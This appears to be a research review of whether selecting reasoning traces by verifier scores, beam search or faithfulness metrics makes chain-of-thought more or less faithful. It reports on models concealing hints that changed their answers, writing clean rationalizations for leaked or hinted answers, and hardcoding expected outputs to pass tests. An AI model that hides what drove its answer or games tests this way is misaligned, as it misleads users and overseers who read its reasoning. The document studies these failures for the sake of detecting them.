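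The same arithmetic applies to concealment. Suppose the model could mention a hint at any of five steps, does so half of the time at each, and the selector always picks a candidate that omits the hint if there is one. Best-of-4 then shows the user a trace that never mentions the hint 12% of the time, and step-level search does so 72% of the time. Best-of-n can make a given kind of trace at most n times as common, but this limit doesn't apply to step-level search, which can multiply the probability by up to four at every step if it picks from four candidates. The increase is probably smaller in real traces, because whether a model mentions a hint at one step isn't independent of whether it does at the others. If the hint could come up at only one step, the two methods would give the same result.

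Each step the program keeps becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so selection can influence the final answer. In best-of-n, selection happens only after the model has answered. This difference helps the defenders, because the selected steps can help produce the answer rather than only accompany it. The shortcut remains, though, since an answer leaked in the prompt can still determine what the model concludes.

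The trace also leaves out why the verifier kept each step, even when it includes every step the model used. On the ticket question, a reader of a beam-search trace would see "the price rises to 50" but not the discarded opening about equal and opposite changes, or the scores that decided between them. With lookahead, the verifier keeps a step partly because of a continuation that the program then discards.

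An early false acceptance does more damage in step-level search than in best-of-n. If a verifier approves "Equal and opposite changes cancel", every continuation starts from that sentence, and the later steps may follow from it correctly. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, warn that with a noisy verifier, the partial traces in a beam search can all converge on the same mistake. They also describe correct but useless steps, such as restatements of the problem, which a step verifier may score highly. Both failures can produce traces that read well step by step.

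Wider search can make this worse. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling with few samples but eventually did worse as the number of samples grew. This happened with two 7-billion-parameter models, on grade-school and competition problems, with both outcome-based and process verifiers. They attribute the decline to verifiers that rank candidates wrongly. The experiments measured accuracy, but the pattern is what Goodhart's law would predict.

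Fadeeva and colleagues offer a gentler method, which samples steps instead of always keeping the top one. It aims for a distribution in which the probability of a trace is proportional to

P(trace) × V(trace)ˢ

where P is the model's own probability of writing the trace, V is the verifier's estimate that it is correct, and s sets how much the verifier counts. The program samples a next step, accepts it with a probability that depends on its score, and otherwise tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The score combines the correctness of the step with a second model's prediction of whether a continuation will reach the right answer. The program repeats this to produce several traces and takes a majority vote on their answers. Across several benchmarks this was more accurate on average than the alternatives.

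The formula also makes the defenders' case precise. If s = 1 and the verifier's estimates are perfectly calibrated, the result is exactly the distribution of the model's own traces, given that they are correct. If "correct" means only that the final answer is right, guided search then has the same effect as an answer check and adds no preference for polish among traces with right answers. Critics can reply that the verifiers in use are far from calibrated, and that ordinary beam search keeps the highest-scoring candidates instead of sampling in proportion to their scores. A predictor of right answers would also tend to give a high score to a step that copies a leaked solution, since that step makes a right answer very likely.

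In an experiment, defenders should therefore expect answers to depend more on the written steps under guided search than in ordinary traces, so that editing a step changes the answer more often. Critics should expect fewer acknowledgements of hints, and a sharper fall than under best-of-n as the number of candidates per step grows. Both could be right, in which case the traces would become, in Jia and colleagues' terms, more necessary to the answer but less complete.

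### What human checkers found in selected solutions

The most useful evidence across the four methods concerns whether the reasoning is valid. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) took solutions with right answers and had people check them for missing steps, logical errors, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. The checkers could ignore small slips that didn't affect the result.

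The experiments on best-of-n and weighted voting used Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B on 90 AIME problems, with a 72-billion-parameter reward model that scored whole solutions. The experiments on step-level search used smaller models on 100 competition problems, with a 7-billion-parameter process verifier. One step-level method was Monte Carlo tree search. The other, Diverse Verifier Tree Search, is a form of beam search that splits the search into independent parts so that one early mistake can't spread to all of them. At each step it samples four continuations, looks a short way ahead and keeps the best. Both methods produce many complete solutions, and best-of-n or a weighted vote then picks one.

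As the number of samples, n, grew, accuracy generally rose under all four methods, both by an automatic check of the answer and by the stricter human standard. The gap between the two accuracies persisted at every n, so drawing more samples gave users more right answers but did not eliminate the flawed solutions behind some of them. Step-level search did not eliminate them either.

This seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues' experiment, in which choosing by a verifier sharply reduced wrong steps, but the two studies made different comparisons. Uesato and colleagues compared a verifier with a majority vote on one set of problems, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each method as n increased. With more samples a system solves harder problems, and flawed solutions were more common on harder problem sets. A selector could therefore get better at avoiding flawed solutions to any given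 problem while the overall gap stayed the same.

Some of the comparisons between models are also based on very few solutions. With best-of-256 on 90 AIME problems, 4 of the 25 right answers from a small Qwen mathematics model had flawed solutions (16.0%), compared with 7 of 27 (25.9%) for a version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. These numbers are so small that they don't establish much about the effect of the training.

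Wang and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of the n samples reached the right answer, which gives the score a perfect selector would get. This score was far higher than best-of-n's by the automatic check, but the gap was considerably smaller by the human standard, because many of the right answers that the reward model had failed to pick came with flawed solutions. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) similarly reports much lower scores on this measure when the reasoning has to be right as well as the answer. Some of a selector's apparent failures to find right answers may therefore be reasonable rejections of bad solutions.

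The individual solutions show why validity is a poor guide to faithfulness. In one AIME problem, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven headed steps, such as "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula", carried out none of them, and then gave the right answer, 245. This trace is invalid and almost certainly unfaithful. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely, and nothing in the written steps could produce 245. The model must have got the answer some other way, perhaps by recalling a published solution.

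In another problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the largest possible sum of the absolute values of a quadratic's three coefficients, given a limit on the quadratic's value. It assumed particular values of the quadratic at three points, solved for the coefficients and got 17. The answer is right, but the checkers correctly called the solution flawed because the model never showed that no other choice gives a larger sum. Even so, this calculation may well be how the model reached 17. A verifier that rejects both this solution and the previous one improves validity, but it may remove a faithful trace when it rejects this one.

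Flawed solutions were also longer on average than right-answer solutions in general, at 876 versus 537 tokens on the competition problems and 1,169 versus 973 on AIME. This could be because harder problems need longer solutions and produce more flaws. Still, a selector that rewards length, like the comparisons in the REPS tournaments, would be more likely to pick flawed solutions.

Models cannot yet replace the human checkers. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two of the open models on 453 solutions, and none detected flawed solutions reliably. Newer models may do better, but detecting a flaw is easier than detecting a rationalization that contains no flaw.

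### How to measure faithfulness under guided search

None of the studies discussed here measured faithfulness under beam search or tree search. The cue test could be adapted to do so. An experimenter would take questions on which a hint changes the model's answer and run beam search with a process verifier, saving every candidate step, including those the verifier rejects. Candidates for the same position share a prompt and earlier steps. If the steps the verifier keeps mention the hint less often than the ones it discards, the verifier selects against mentioning the hint at that point.

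That preference could still come from the answers, because a step that mentions the hint may lead to a different answer. To control for this, the experimenter would continue each candidate several times without a verifier, record the answers, and compare only candidates that usually lead to the same answer. A second search that discards candidates at random would show how much of any effect comes from the verifier rather than the search procedure. Comparing the original search with best-of-n, using the same verifier and number of generated tokens, would show whether choosing step by step makes a difference.

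The experimenter would also have to decide whether to give the verifier the hint. Wang and colleagues' checkers counted introducing conditions absent from the problem as a logical error. A verifier given only the bare question could treat "the professor thinks it is 40" as such an error and reject the one step that shows the user where the answer came from. A verifier given the hint would be less likely to reject that step for this reason, but the hint might sway its judgment too. Running the search both ways would show whether the verifier penalizes disclosing the hint even when the hint is in its input, or only when it is missing.

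Finally, the experimenter would edit steps in the finished traces and see whether the answers change. If editing had more effect but acknowledgements fell, guided search would be producing traces that do lead to the answer but omit what influenced them. If editing had more effect and acknowledgements held steady, the defenders would have their first direct evidence that step-level selection makes traces more faithful.

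## Selecting traces for faithfulness itself

The selectors covered so far score traces for right answers, sound steps or responses that people like. If some of them favour rationalizations, the cause may be what they score rather than selection itself. A selector that accepted faithful traces at a higher rate than unfaithful ones would raise the share of faithful traces, but it would need a score that can measure the faithfulness of a single trace. Researchers proposed several candidates in 2026, and tests so far give little reason to trust them.

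### Comparing each step with a damaged version

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, describe a selector that picks one trace from a pool in three stages:

1. A language model reads the question and the trace several times (three in the experiments) and judges whether the trace leads to the correct answer. Its average confidence in that verdict, counting every "False" as zero, is the consistency score C. Traces with C = 0 drop out.
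2. The program cuts the trace after a step and has the model write a different continuation with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. The model then chooses between the original continuation and the damaged one. The share of these comparisons that the original wins is F, the "intra-chain faithfulness".
3. The program multiplies the two scores and returns the trace with the highest F · C.

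Models tend to approve of their own writing, but the second stage compares two continuations written by the same model, so this known bias should favour neither. One geometry problem asks for a side of a right triangle. A sound trace, which found that the hypotenuse is 10 and the side is √51, scored 0.998. A trace that treated the side as the hypotenuse gave the answer 10 and scored 0.

Sun, Zuo and colleagues tested the selector with four models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general-knowledge questions. The full version, which cuts the trace after every step, had the best or second-best accuracy in 8 of 12 settings. With GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for a majority vote over three runs. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school problems, it was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the vote. The selected traces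 were also useful as worked examples in a prompt. GPT-3.5 got 63.4% of the general-knowledge questions right when given five of them, compared with 49.6% when given five ordinary examples.

The full version needs about three model calls per step plus one, or 31 for a ten-step trace, even with only one kind of error. A lighter version that checks three random cuts needs 7 calls, and the vote needs 3.

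These experiments measured accuracy, not faithfulness in the sense of reporting what produced the answer. Sun, Zuo and colleagues define F by the logical links between steps and the correctness of their content, so it measures validity. The criterion in the comparison prompt is the "more logical, coherent, and fluent continuation", so convincing writing also raises F. If a model copies a leaked answer and writes a correct derivation for it, that derivation should win nearly every comparison against a damaged version. Like the contrastive confidence score, F measures whether the steps fit together, which they also do in a good rationalization.

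F can also penalize a faithful trace. One question asked for the value of 1 raised to an enormous power, and a trace that included the irrelevant statement that any number to the power of 0 is 1 scored 0.596. But if the model used that rule to reach its answer, a trace without the statement would be tidier and slightly less faithful.

The accuracy results have a separate weakness. The published prompt for C has a field for the correct answer, labelled "ground_truth". If the experiments filled it from the answer key, the selector was partly checking answers against that key, and it couldn't perform as well on a question whose answer nobody knows.

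### Ranking traces by an editing test

Researchers can also score a trace by intervening on it and observing the effect on the answer, instead of asking a model to judge it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled 40 traces per question from three small open models and ranked them by one faithfulness metric. They then trained each model either to imitate the top trace or to prefer it to the bottom one, and scored the trained model on the other metrics to see whether the gains carried over.

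Four of the metrics are versions of the editing test. They cut off the last third of the trace, insert a mistake, replace the text with dots, or paraphrase it, and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. A large fall counts as faithful, except for paraphrasing, where the answer should stay put. A fifth metric changes the model instead of the text. For each step, it trains the model to forget the knowledge in that step, then counts the share of steps whose loss changes the answer. (A sixth, which compares the input words that matter for the trace with those that matter for the answer, was too slow to train on.)

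The table shows the number of training runs, out of 12, in which each metric rose. The last row is out of 11 because the researchers left out one run with very poor results.

| Trained on | Cut short | Mistake | Dots | Paraphrase | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Dots | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
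| Forgetting | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

Improving the forgetting metric also raised the four editing metrics in 36 of 44 cases (82%), while improving one editing metric raised another in only 96 of 144 (67%). Training on inserted mistakes made paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 runs. These two metrics may conflict, because the mistakes metric rewards a model for reacting to changes in the trace and the paraphrasing metric rewards it for ignoring them. The five metrics don't all measure the same property, so the choice of metric partly decides which traces count as faithful.

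The gains from preference training were also small, averaging 0.020 on metrics that mostly run from −1 to 1. The most reliable metric is the least practical because it takes about 20 minutes per trace on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.04 seconds for the metric that cuts the trace short. Scoring 40 traces for one question would take more than 13 hours.

When Sun, Wang and colleagues read the traces whose scores had risen most, they found that many now agreed better with their own answers. This makes the traces more consistent, but it can also make the reasoning worse. In one example, the question was which wheel would stop a car quickest. The model's original trace supported dry brake pads, but its answer was the option with wet ones. After training, the answer was still wet pads, and the trace now said that water increases friction by acting "as a bonding agent". The model's score on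 the test that cuts the trace short rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new trace may well have led the model to its answer, in which case the score is right and the trace is faithful, even though its reasoning is wrong. It may also be a better rationalization of the same mistake. In eight other cases, the inserted-mistake score rose mainly because the trace lost redundant sentences, which has no clear connection to faithfulness.

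### Information-flow measures as a score

Jia and colleagues turn their conditions of sufficiency, completeness and necessity into numbers that a program could compute for each trace. For sufficiency, an outside model reads the trace without the prompt, and its uncertainty about the answer is the score. For the other two, the program measures how sensitive the answer is to each token. Let gₜ be how strongly a small change to the model's representation of token t would affect the probability of the answer. Then

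prompt share = Σ gₜ over the prompt / Σ gₜ over all tokens

trace share = Σ gₜ over the trace / Σ gₜ over all tokens

A high prompt share suggests a shortcut, and a high trace share suggests that the model used its written steps.

All three measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, as did the cue test. This is weak evidence that they work, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still rank two models correctly half the time.

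Better evidence comes from training experiments in which Jia and colleagues changed reinforcement learning so that only the trace tokens directly shaped what the model learned. In one task, models had to repair faulty programs but could pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. Models cheated in this way after both ordinary and modified training. Their traces almost never showed it after ordinary training, but after the modified training the hardcoded table usually appeared in the trace, and the prompt share was lower. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics without any hints. It then followed wrong hints about as often under either method, but with the modified training its trace at least implicitly reflected the hint in about 90% of the cases where it followed one.

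The measures changed along with disclosure when training changed the model. The experiments did not test whether the measures can sort sixteen traces by the same model for the same question, as a selector must. The modified training also acts on the same links between prompt and answer that the measures count, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

If these measures were used to select traces, they would miss nudged reasoning. If the professor's opinion leads the model to write that the changes cancel, and that sentence leads it to answer 40, the trace share would be high, the prompt share could be low, and an outside reader could easily predict the answer. The trace would even satisfy the completeness condition without mentioning the professor, because once it states that the changes cancel, the opinion adds nothing. Selection may also favour longer traces, since the trace share adds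 up sensitivity over tokens.

### How the scores do on labelled traces

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there can be no gold metric for faithfulness without knowing a model's underlying reasoning, so existing metrics are only proxies. The nearest substitute is a set of traces that people have labelled individually. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides such a set and uses it to compare eleven detection methods.

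*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* analyses about 1,300 of these traces from four models. For each score it reports U, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. A U of 0.5 means the score separates the two no better than chance.

| Score | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing steps | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
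| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Whether the answer is right | 0.70 | – | – |

The step-removal score, a standard version of the editing test, does worse than guessing. Among traces with right answers, people labelled 86.4% as faithful. If U were the same within each question, showing the user the higher-scoring of two such traces would lower that share to about 82.5%, so a selector built to favour faithful traces would instead favour rationalizations.

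The paper suggests this may be because a model that really solved the problem can often work out a missing step again, so removing the step barely changes its answer. A rationalization may be more closely tied to the answer it was written to support. The score therefore reflects how closely the text and the answer are linked, which is roughly what improved in many of the FaithMATE traces.

No metric in the analysis did detectably better than chance on wrong answers, where 69% of the labelled unfaithfulness occurred. The metric most similar to FACT-E counts steps that don't follow from earlier ones. It reached 0.62 on right answers, mostly because the count correlated with the length of the trace.

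The judge looks much better, but both it and the people who made the labels were assessing written traces. Sun, Wang and colleagues chose not to use human ratings because people cannot observe the computation inside a model. If a rationalization deceives the annotators, a judge that is also deceived gets credit for agreeing with them. *Two Regimes* includes a convincing rationalization by Llama-3.1-8B, which first answered an algebra question with option E. Given a hint that pointed to B, it wrote a clean derivation of B that never mentioned the hint.

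The step-removal score does poorly even if the labels are unreliable, because it was also inverted on traces where the researchers knew from an experiment that a hint had changed the answer. The paper cites another 2026 evaluation in which related editing metrics did worse than chance on traces with a constructed ground truth.

### Why the highest score overstates faithfulness

Even an unbiased score overstates the faithfulness of the trace it is used to select. Suppose the lighter version of FACT-E, with one kind of error, is used to score sixteen traces, each of which would win 70% of all possible comparisons. With three random comparisons per trace, each trace has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of winning all three, and the chance that at least one of the sixteen does so is 99.9%. The user would almost always see a trace with F = 1, although every trace's true score is 0.7.

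Selection can still help if the traces differ in faithfulness. Suppose their true faithfulness has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement adds random error of the same size, both normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 16 traces then has an average score of 0.75 but an average true faithfulness of only 0.62, so half of the apparent improvement is measurement error. With 40 traces, the figures are 0.81 and 0.65, so a larger pool widens the gap between the selected trace's score and its true faithfulness.

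The remedy is to score the winner again with fresh edits and report only the second result, which would average 0.62 for the winner of sixteen. *Two Regimes* guards against a similar error when it picks a model's best-performing layer. It compares the result with that of the best layer found after shuffling the labels, which shows how well the best layer would do by luck. FaithMATE's reported gains also avoid the problem, because they come from new traces by the trained models, not the traces that won the ranking. But scoring again removes only random error, so a metric that favours short traces or tight arguments will favour them just as much the second time.

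### What a selector would have to observe

A selector needs evidence about what changed the answer, and most of that evidence lies outside the trace. *CASE* (2026) uses two interventions, one that changes the trace but keeps the question and one that changes the question but keeps the trace. If the model relies on its trace, only the first should change the answer.

This would catch an answer that bypasses the trace, but not nudged reasoning, where the hint affects the answer by changing the trace. On the ticket question, the selector would also need new traces from a prompt that omits the professor's opinion, as in the counterfactual test that Ferreira and colleagues used to inform a reward model. If most of the new traces end in 37.50, the opinion mattered.

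That comparison applies to the whole batch, but the selector has to choose a single trace. A developer could compare the probability the model assigns to a silent trace with and without the professor's opinion in the prompt. If the trace is much more probable with the opinion, the opinion probably helped produce it. This takes only one extra pass over each trace, but someone still has to guess which part of the prompt to remove.

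Evidence from inside the model might make it easier to select for faithfulness. Barez and colleagues recommend methods such as activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run into another to see which ones change the answer. *Two Regimes* tried linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values. The probes could pick out unfaithful traces among wrong answers for Llama and among right answers for Qwen, but the paper found no signal that worked for both. Probes trained on traces in which a model had been told to justify a given answer did not work on the human-labelled traces. Probes trained on cases where a hint had changed the answer without being mentioned sometimes did. Rationalizations written on instruction may therefore be poor training examples for a faithfulness selector.

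The selector must then compare this evidence with what each trace says. Rewarding every mention of a hint would not be enough, because traces sometimes mention hints that did not change the answer. If a rerun without the hint shows that it changed the answer, as in the earlier example with sixteen traces, the selector could choose one of the four traces that mention it. If no trace mentioned the hint, the system itself would have to tell the user about it.
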